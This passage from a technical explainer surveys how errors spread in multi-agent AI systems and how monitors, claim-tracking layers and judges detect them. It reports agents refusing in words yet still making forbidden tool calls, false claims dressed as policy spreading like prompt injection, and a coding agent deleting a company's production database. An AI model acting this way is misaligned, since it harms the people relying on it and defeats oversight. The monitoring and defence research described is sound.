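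Many coordinators need reliability far above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the method. In a rough calculation starting from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, assuming a constant risk of failure per minute gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Using a logistic curve through the 50% and 80% estimates, the type of curve METR uses, gives about 44 seconds.

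The published horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in human task times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

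METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which makes them easier than much ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. In METR's November update, models also did worse on tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

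## How errors pass between agents

A team of agents can fail in an additional way, because one agent's output becomes another's input. If that output contains an error, the receiving agent starts its work with the error in its context.

### What a handoff leaves out

Suppose the cold-store coordinator asks a worker to check on the repair. The engineer has written in the ticket that they are stuck behind a closed bridge and will try after lunch if it reopens. The worker reports that the engineer is coming this afternoon. The coordinator stores "repair this afternoon", and another worker reads only that line when deciding whether to move the vaccine.

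Handoffs are supposed to shorten information, but this one left out the source and the condition about the bridge, which the last agent needed. Without them, the agent can't tell one engineer's hopeful note from a confirmed appointment. Suppose the engineer has a 70% chance of arriving, and the clinic wants a second repair company called whenever the chance is below 90%. An agent that reads the original note would call the second company, but one that reads only "repair this afternoon" would not, and in three cases out of ten nobody would come.

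Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe this as a basic cost of teamwork. A single agent keeps its whole history in one context, whereas a team has to compress that history into messages. Information theory puts a limit on what the receiver can recover. If $X$ is what the first agent observed, $Y$ is its message, and $Z$ is whatever the receiver concludes from $Y$ alone, then

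$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. However capable the receiving model is, it can't reconstruct the closed bridge from a message that omits it. It has to go back to the ticket.

A team of agents does not always lose more information than a single agent with a long context. In Kim and colleagues' error analysis, failures to use established information fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2% to 8.3% when a coordinator combined the workers' findings. Wang and colleagues traced few failed runs to a faulty handoff, although a handoff can pass on an error that started elsewhere.

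### Agreement without independent evidence

Suppose three workers all report that a repair is under way. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three are wrong in only 0.1% of cases. But if half of each worker's errors have a common cause, such as the same outdated copy of the tickets, all three are wrong in about 5% of cases. That is fifty times as often, even though each worker is still right 90% of the time and the coordinator receives the same three messages.

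Agents that read one another's messages can create this problem even without a shared database. One agent makes a claim, a second repeats it, and a third cites both. The coordinator then has three reports that all rest on one observation. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *false consensus* as a state in which the share of agents that have adopted a false claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

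In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a factual error lowered accuracy much more when all the agents received it than when only one did. They tested six workflows with three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Inserting an error into the material given to all the agents lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate without inserted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. Some of the gap between shared and single-agent errors is expected, because a shared error also reaches the agent that writes the answer. But the results suggest that other agents are a much better safeguard when they have a clean copy of the evidence.

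### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tracked a single false claim through six agent frameworks with three or four agents each. They put an outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the claim. In the sixth, LangChain, the final adoption rate was 89.2%. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

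These rates overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because models learn to follow their standing instructions. When the researchers inserted plain false claims into ordinary messages, the claims almost never reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on logic and calculation tasks, where 46.7% of them did. Claims got through far more often when the researchers presented them as official policy or urgent security fixes, a form of prompt injection.

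The effect also depends on where the claim enters. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs workers, a claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent. A claim that started with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it had to pass through the coordinator first.

To describe the spread, the team borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the false claim in round $t$. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability $\delta$. Each upstream agent $j$ that holds the claim passes it on with probability $\beta$. Then

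$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j \to i}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

If $\beta = 0.3$, an agent that receives the claim from one other agent has a 30% chance of adopting it. If it receives the claim from three other agents, the chance is about 66% ($1 - 0.7^3$), even if all three are repeating the same source.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation is almost linear, and the model predicts that the claim will spread if

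$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output. Its spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, measures how strongly the network's loops multiply a signal in each round. The radius is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for a coordinator with three workers and 3 for four agents that all read one another. In one set of LangGraph runs, the fitted values were $\beta = 0.42$ and $\delta = 0.08$. Since $0.42 \times 1.73 \approx 0.73$ is well above 0.08, the model predicts spread, and the claim did reach 80% of the agents.

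However, the criterion is unreliable as a warning sign. A one-way chain has no loops, so $\rho(A) = 0$ and the criterion never predicts spread. Yet when Xie and colleagues tested a five-agent chain, a marker planted at the start reached about 92% of the agents. The criterion also gives false warnings. With a defence switched on, the fitted values for LangGraph were $\beta = 0.07$ and $\delta = 0$, which still satisfy the inequality, although the claim reached only 18% of the agents. They call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

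The test of the model's fit across different networks is also limited because it tracked a random codeword. It therefore measured whether agents copied a string, not whether they believed a claim. The model fitted less well on traces with actual false claims.

### Teams compared with single agents

Kim and colleagues measured whether teams do better or worse than a single agent overall. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models (eight on two of the benchmarks), six benchmarks and five architectures. One architecture was a single agent, and the other four were teams:

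- **Independent:** the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator directs the workers and checks their results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the workers, which can also exchange messages.

The researchers gave every architecture the same tools and total reasoning budget. The table shows each team's change relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

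| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
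| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Teams did well on the finance tasks because the work splits naturally, so one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. But in PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and used much of its fixed budget on messages. The drop in performance on PlanCraft therefore reflects coordination overhead as well as any errors that spread. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents.

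### The 17.2-fold figure

The study's most quoted result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the time on average, and even doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

Kim and colleagues derived both trace-level estimates from the tokens in the execution records, to measure the extra work that coordination failures create. They estimate that teams fail at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The average success rates in the paper imply similar or smaller ratios, at 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones.

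The 17.2 figure is also hard to interpret as errors spreading between agents, because the agents in an independent team exchange no messages. The study records a 0% coordination failure rate for them, and their factual error rate was only 4.6% higher than a single agent's. The high figure may instead reflect several agents making unchecked errors in parallel.

The team also fitted a regression to predict performance. It had an $R^2$ of 0.373 on held-out configurations, while a simpler version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The measures of coordination therefore added very little, and error amplification had no significant effect of its own ($p = 0.658$).

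The regression was more useful for choosing between architectures, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. The most robust pattern was that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, and tend to hurt once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Models newer than those in the study, the latest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceed 45% on many more tasks, so fewer tasks would benefit from a team if the pattern holds.

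### Predicting how far an error will travel

Measuring each agent separately can show where in a team an error grows or shrinks. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), a fault-injection framework for multi-agent systems, examines the effect of the workflow's structure and tests ways to recover. According to Yu and colleagues' comparison of methods, it does not combine measurements of individual agents into a prediction for the whole system. Their own method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), does this in five steps:

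1. Run each question twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with an inserted error.
2. Have a judge model compare the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 in four categories: wrong facts, fabricated content, departures from the source and irrelevant material.
3. Fit two matrices for each agent. The matrix $A$ estimates how changes in the incoming messages alter the agent's input, and $M$ estimates how changes in the input alter its output.
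4. Multiply the matrices along each path through the workflow and add up the paths.
5. For a new question, measure the change only where the error enters, and use the combined matrix to predict the change in the final answer.

Here is an invented case with two agents and two categories, wrong facts and unsupported claims. A worker reads the repair tickets and reports to the coordinator. An error in a ticket changes the worker's input by 0.5 in the first category and 0 in the second. Suppose the fitted matrices are

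$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad
A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad
M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The worker's report then changes by

$$M_1\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The worker has corrected a little of the wrong fact but added an unsupported claim. The handoff drops the source, which raises the second number, so the coordinator's input changes by $(0.4,\ 0.2)$. The coordinator's decision changes by

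$$M_2\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector's length has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.32, so this team weakens the error but doesn't remove it. If the coordinator looked up facts itself and the top-left entry of $M_2$ fell to 0.2, the final change would be $(0.18,\ 0.1)$, with a length of about 0.21. A developer could use this calculation to compare improving the coordinator's check with improving the worker's report before building either.

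Yu and colleagues tested how well REPA ranks conditions, such as different workflows and error locations, by how much the final answer changes. The rank correlation between predictions and measurements averaged 0.84 across the three models, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Direct regression, which predicts the change from the inserted error without modelling the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average prediction error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression.

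The team also used REPA to find weak points. When they disabled agents in six workflows, accuracy dropped to about 0.17. Restoring the one agent that REPA selected in each workflow raised accuracy to 0.31, almost as high as the 0.32 of the intact workflows.

REPA predicts changes in content, not failures. An answer can change a lot and remain correct, or be wrong both with and without the inserted error. In the main prediction test, the judge's input included information about the inserted error and an instruction to ignore it, but the information may still have influenced the scores. All three models were from the Qwen family. None of the workflows used tools, so the method is untested on a coordinator that acts on outside systems.

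### When the next agent corrects the error

Experiments with inserted errors can make teams look worse than they are, because agents also correct one another's ordinary mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed such mistakes through 500 chains of two or three agents writing about ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The researchers split each text into claims and gave the text a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and a judge model.

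In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims that the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2% were errors that the next agent corrected, 19.4% were errors it weakened, 21.3% were errors it left unchanged, and 7.3% were errors it made worse.

But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Agents deleted 11.4% of the tracked claims, which accounts for some of the lower hallucination score. In a further 3.8%, the next agent distorted or removed a claim that had been correct. A vaguer text contains fewer false statements, but a coordinator may need the missing detail.

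These chains made correction easier because every agent received the original question and the full text of all earlier answers, so no information was lost between agents. The published averages also imply that GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main runs and Llama always answered third. Part of the improvement could therefore come from Llama's lower hallucination score rather than from the agents working together.

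In a separate test of different orders, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 came last, compared with 0.418 when it came first in the main runs. GPT-5.3 thus did better by about 0.08 to 0.09 when it had other agents' drafts to work from, which suggests that roughly half of the original drop of 0.15 was real correction.

Kim and colleagues also found evidence that agents can correct errors by communicating. Teams whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on the finance tasks, where numbers are easy to check.

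### Why copies of one model share mistakes

A second agent is less likely to catch an error if it runs on the same model as the first. Both copies have the same training and therefore the same gaps in knowledge, so one will probably accept a false statement that the other wrote. Giving one copy the role of "reviewer" changes its instructions but not what it learned in training.

The chain experiments fit this explanation. The hallucination score was 0.418 without revision, 0.371 when one model revised its own answer, and 0.272 for the chain of three different models. The comparison is only suggestive, because the mixed chain also had an extra agent and ended with the model that scored best.

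Mixing different models in a team does not reliably help. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised ones did 2 points better. The researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger model in each mix.

Different models can also make the same mistake when they read the same false source. Yang and colleagues tested models from several companies and found that they often repeated plausible but wrong search results. In the cold store, a second agent would therefore be a better check if it read the thermometers itself instead of only the first agent's report, whichever models the two agents use.

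### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that checks each message between agents before delivery. GPT-4o-mini first splits the message into separate claims. A small language model then compares each claim with a graph of claims the layer has already confirmed. The graph records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it.

The layer passes on any claim that follows from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the layer returns the whole message, with the conflicting evidence, to the agent that wrote it to be rewritten. After a set number of failed attempts, the layer removes the claim and sends the rest of the message.

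Claims that the graph neither supports nor contradicts are harder to handle. In the fast mode, the layer tags them as uncertain and forwards them, so the next agent can see that they are unconfirmed, which is information a normal handoff loses. In the strict mode, the layer checks every uncertain claim against a knowledge base. In the balanced mode, it checks only those from influential agents, such as a coordinator.

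The team tested the layer on three frameworks using false claims, some stated plainly and others made to look authoritative. A run counted as clean if the false claim did not affect the final result.

| Protection | Clean runs | Clean runs with a usable result | Tokens per usable clean run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
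| Guard that checks message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim tracking, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The two guards kept most results clean mainly by stopping the work. Claim tracking did much better because it could remove one bad claim and let the rest of the message through. The rise from 32% to 89% is relative to agents that reviewed their own messages. In a separate test, only 2.2% of runs were clean without any protection. The figure was 3.1% when the researchers kept the screening but switched off the blocking, so detecting false claims did almost nothing unless the layer also blocked them.

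The layer was less effective in LangGraph, where only 58.3% of runs in the fast mode stayed clean when the false claim looked like company policy. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A clinic could build one for facts such as the permitted temperature range, but that knowledge base would not show whether the engineer has crossed the bridge. The layer could mark that claim as uncertain, but somebody would still have to phone the engineer to check.

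## Detecting errors while the system runs

Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced contained evidence that contradicted the error, but the agents did not use it. A monitor can look for such evidence during the run, though the evidence it finds depends on what it inspects.

| What the check inspects | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of a call | Invented tools, missing arguments, wrong types | Valid calls with wrong values | Microseconds |
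| Recorded tool outputs | Invented values, wrong sums | Errors and gaps in the outputs | Little if done in code |
| State of the outside system | Changes that failed | Correctly executed wrong decisions | An extra query per change |
| The model's uncertainty | Guesses, ambiguous requests | Confident mistakes | From nothing to several extra answers |
| Whole trajectory | Loops, drift, ignored evidence | The exact step, in most long runs | Grows with the length of the run |

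### The form of a call

The harness can compare every call with the tool's schema before running it, but a wrong value of the right type still passes.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested how much one wrong but valid argument affects the outcome of a task. Seven older models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, did simulated weather, calendar and medical tasks twice. In one run, the test software replaced an argument of the first tool call, for example changing London to Manchester. The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs of runs in which every call in the altered run passed the schema check, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice that the result was for the wrong city and repeat the call.

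A harness should also check that at least one tool ran. In 469 of Gurram's runs with commercial models, no tool ran. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. A rule that rejects such outputs would take a few lines of code.

### Agreement with recorded tool outputs

A monitor can compare the agent's answer with what the tools returned, as the RetryRealistic monitor does when it recalculates totals. A crude check can do harm by blocking correct answers. Gurram's monitor withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers, of which only 24% were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. The rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values.

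Another rule, which stopped a run after its second tool error, did better because 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong. But Gurram then rescored the runs with a stricter method that checked the calls, the resulting state and the reported values. By that measure, only 54% of the tasks on which the monitor withheld an answer would have gone wrong, compared with 70% of all tasks, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per run.

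Checks of this type cannot correct the outputs themselves. The thermometer reading in Fahrenheit and last week's ticket data would both pass, because the coordinator repeats them accurately.

### The state of the outside system

The clinic can catch false success reports about the stock database by re-reading the record after every change, as described earlier. To check van bookings the same way, it would need a tool for looking them up, because the courier offers tools only for booking and cancelling.

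The comparison has to include the task as well as the call, because if the coordinator updated B-240 by mistake, re-reading B-240 would confirm the wrong change. The search might also return an outdated copy. For equipment, the physical-model checks described earlier serve a similar purpose.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* illustrates the value of external feedback. In software engineering, agents' own reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time. Failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Agents operating computers usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The study attributes this difference to the feedback each environment provides, which is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

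### The model's own uncertainty

A monitor can look for errors using the probabilities the model assigned to its words, its stated confidence, or the disagreement among several of its answers to the same question. These signals help detect when the model is guessing, but they are much less useful when a tool returns a wrong but believable number, because such a number does little to lower the model's confidence.

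A useful signal can also disappear before anything acts on it. In their April 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues use the term *uncertainty propagation* for what happens to a sign of doubt as it passes to other parts of a system. They describe each statement of doubt as

$$u = \langle s, o, d, r, (a, c)\rangle.$$

The signal is $s$, such as "60%", and $o$ is what it is about. Its role $d$ is its use, such as warning a person or choosing the next action. $r$ is the place where the signal becomes available, $a$ is the party whose doubt it expresses, and $c$ is the party that uses it.

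Suppose the cold-store coordinator finds an undated ticket for the cooling unit and assigns a 60% probability that the repair is current. It saves the note "repair under way". The next run loads the note and assigns 95% confidence that no new ticket is needed, given a repair. If a current repair is the only good reason not to open a ticket, the combined confidence should be only about 57% ($0.6 \times 0.95$). The coordinator acts on 95% because the note omitted the 60% confidence, $s$.

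A number can also keep its value but be misinterpreted later. For example, a 90% score for having copied the ticket correctly might be misread as a 90% chance that the engineer will come. Xia and colleagues call this *object drift*. In a *role mismatch*, the system treats a score designed for ranking answers as permission to act.

The survey covers several ways to carry doubt forward:

- **Across steps.** Some systems calculate each step's uncertainty from a local part and a part inherited from earlier steps. The cold-store note could keep "60%, undated ticket" next to the claim.
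- **At decisions.** Some systems ask the user when a tool's argument is ambiguous, or pass the task to a stronger model when confidence falls below a threshold.
- **Between components.** A program can combine a tool's uncertainty with the model's, and agents can attach a confidence or a list of open questions to their messages.

There is little evidence that these methods prevent failures. The survey gives no effect sizes, and it lists evaluating propagation as an open problem because researchers mostly test whether a signal is accurate where it arises. It does cite evidence that when the wording of answers expresses uncertainty, people rely less on doubtful ones and do tasks more accurately. Xie and colleagues' claim-tracking layer tagged unconfirmed claims and kept most runs clean, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of the tags. Detailed signals are also harder to pass on.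 An interval holds more information than a single score, but the next program may be unable to use it.

### Loops, drift and the whole trajectory

Some errors become visible only over several steps. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, July 2026) tests simple indicators for two of them. The first, which the paper calls *operational hallucination*, occurs when an agent keeps taking actions that fit its own reasoning but not the actual state of the task. The paper's program flags a loop after three identical tool calls in a row. The second, *safety drift*, occurs when an agent's declared refusal gradually gives way to forbidden actions, so the program compares what the agent wrote with what it did.

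A small pilot study tested older models, such as GPT-4o, on four tasks. In one run, an agent calculated a company's average profit correctly, then kept re-reading the file and recalculating until it reached the turn limit. When asked to delete a patient's record for fun, four of seven models refused in words but still made tool calls.

The team proposes a layer between the model and its tools that ends loops and blocks calls that contradict an earlier refusal. They tested the blocking rule by replaying the recorded drift runs, and it flagged an unsafe call in every run before anything changed. The replay did not cover loops, and it provides little evidence about false alarms because the study included only one harmless task.

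The loop rule can flag sensible behavior, such as reading a thermometer three times in a row, so a harness should also check whether the results differ, or apply the rule only to calls that change something. The rule also misses an agent that alternates between two calls. It would have missed the 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner because the agent was writing messages and making no tool calls.

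A second model can read the whole record of a run and look for any kind of mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures* tested six models as judges on 1,423 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best judge for each type of task found the exact step of that mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs, 32.3% of failed computer-use runs and 63.2% of failed science runs. The science runs averaged 10 steps, about a third as long as the others. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

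The researchers also trained Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters, which located first mistakes better than these much larger models. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at each computer-use task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. A coordinator can't choose among finished bookings in this way, but the result is encouraging for live monitoring because a small judge needs little enough compute to run often.

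A judge that re-reads the whole run after every step reads $n(n+1)/2$ steps in a run of $n$. For 100 steps, that is 5,050 instead of the 100 it would read if it read each step once. Reusing earlier computation reduces the work, as does checking only before actions that are hard to undo. Simple text searches need even less computation, but in the study's safety audit, one missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions.

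### Why self-review adds little

The easiest check to set up is to have the coordinator review its own output. This can catch a wrong sum if the correct rows are in the prompt, but rereading the same text can't reveal missing rows or an outdated ticket, and it may only make the coordinator more confident.

Models also overlook errors that they could correct. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites tests in which 14 open models without extended reasoning failed to correct mistakes in their own output but corrected the same mistakes when they came from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. The paper therefore recommends reviewing the work in a new session, where the model receives it as somebody else's text. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, agents noticed their first mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven.

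Self-review can help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that correction guided by a model's own checks fixed more answers than it broke, although over repeated rounds the models got worse at recognising answers that were already correct. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that improves self-correction. Checking work against new evidence is more dependable. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) obtained such evidence by having the spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculate an agent's work. The experiments suggest that, even with this evidence, an independent observer judges the work better than the model that produced it.

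### How independent are two checkers?

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and an alarm from either one is enough. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error in $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of cases. If each misses a share $m$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the joint share is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the pair misses $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 12\%$ of errors. The second checker still helps, but the pair misses three times as many errors as two independent checkers would.

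Correlations of this size are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine LLMs label the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, when independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. The paper converts $n$ correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

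Nine judges with correlation $\rho = 0.39$ are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation can never raise that number above $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check product data, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If those figures applied to our two checkers, the pair would miss 12.5% of errors with related models and 9.4% with unrelated ones, so using a model from another family would help somewhat. Both papers studied labelling, where all judges read the same material, so neither shows how much a checker with its own evidence would help.

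### False alarms when errors are rare

Detection rates say little about how useful an alarm is. If a share $\pi$ of steps contains an error, and a checker flags a share $r$ of the wrong steps and $f$ of the correct ones, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose 1% of steps are wrong. Each checker in the table catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct steps, and the checkers miss errors and raise false alarms independently of one another.

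| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct steps flagged | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One checker | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Two checkers, either can raise the alarm | 96% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Two checkers, both must agree | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |

The arrangement that catches the most errors also produces the most false alarms, so the best arrangement depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only triggers an extra thermometer reading, false alarms are tolerable because the reading takes almost no effort. If every alarm wakes the pharmacist, both checkers should probably have to agree, or the pharmacist will stop paying attention.

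Current judges flag far more than 5% of correct work. In the software runs of *Locating Hidden Failures*, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of 306 failed runs, and 61% of its alarms were real, so it must also have flagged about 161 of the 294 correct runs, or 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the correct runs but caught only 32% of the failures. About half of these runs had failed, and in a more reliable system a smaller share of the alarms would be real. If one of the cold store's 96 daily runs failed, a judge with GPT-5.5's rates would produce about 52 false alarms a day.

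### Finding the responsible agent and step

After an alarm or a failure, somebody has to find out where the run went wrong. *Failure attribution* is the task of naming the responsible agent and step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* gives a formal definition of the decisive step, the one whose correction would have saved the task. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if trajectory $\tau$ failed, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the trajectory that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. The error is decisive if

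$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the agent and step responsible for each one, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In 2025, the best automatic methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%, so developers could not rely on these methods.

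By October 2026, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, had reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Their method works in four stages:

1. An LLM and ordinary code build a graph of which steps use the results or instructions of earlier ones.
2. The LLM lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and how later steps used, worsened or corrected the result.
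4. It compares the candidates and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

One task was to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The graph connected the three steps, and the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

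The method made the difference here, because the same new models still found only 14.7% to 17.9% of the steps when they read the whole log and answered at once. But a person debugging a system may need only the approximate location of the error. When answers within three steps of the label counted as correct, the simple method scored 60.9% to 72.8% and DeFA scored 69.0% to 71.7%.

More complete logs also make errors easier to locate. For 220 failures, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded the system's configuration and what each agent received and wrote. With outputs alone, their best method for reading logs found the faulty step in 17% of cases. The full record raised this to 30%, and re-running the system to test suspicions raised it to 33%. In these tests, the judge reading the logs had the task's correct answer. Without it, as is normal during a run,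 accuracy with the full record fell from 30% to 26%.

Scores look much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where DeFA identifies the exact step in up to 80.3% of cases. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers produced its 12,326 failures by inserting an error into successful runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that the insertion leaves traces. For two of the agent systems, a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found 95% to 100% of the errors. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the error. Judges trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, compared with at most 9 points for untrained judges.

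Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark closer to live monitoring, in which a judge reads a run turn by turn and must flag the first error. A word-based classifier that received only the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The cause of this gap is uncertain because there were only 55 natural failures, and they came mostly from a different type of task. Anyone choosing a monitor for a real coordinator should still test it on natural failures, preferably from that coordinator's own logs.

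## Limiting what a wrong decision can do

Monitors miss some errors and detect others only after the coordinator has acted. Developers can limit the damage from these errors by restricting what the coordinator's tools and credentials permit. In April 2026, a small software company lost its live database because several of these restrictions were missing.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database from the cloud provider Railway. The company's founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway's Abdelwahab gives another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

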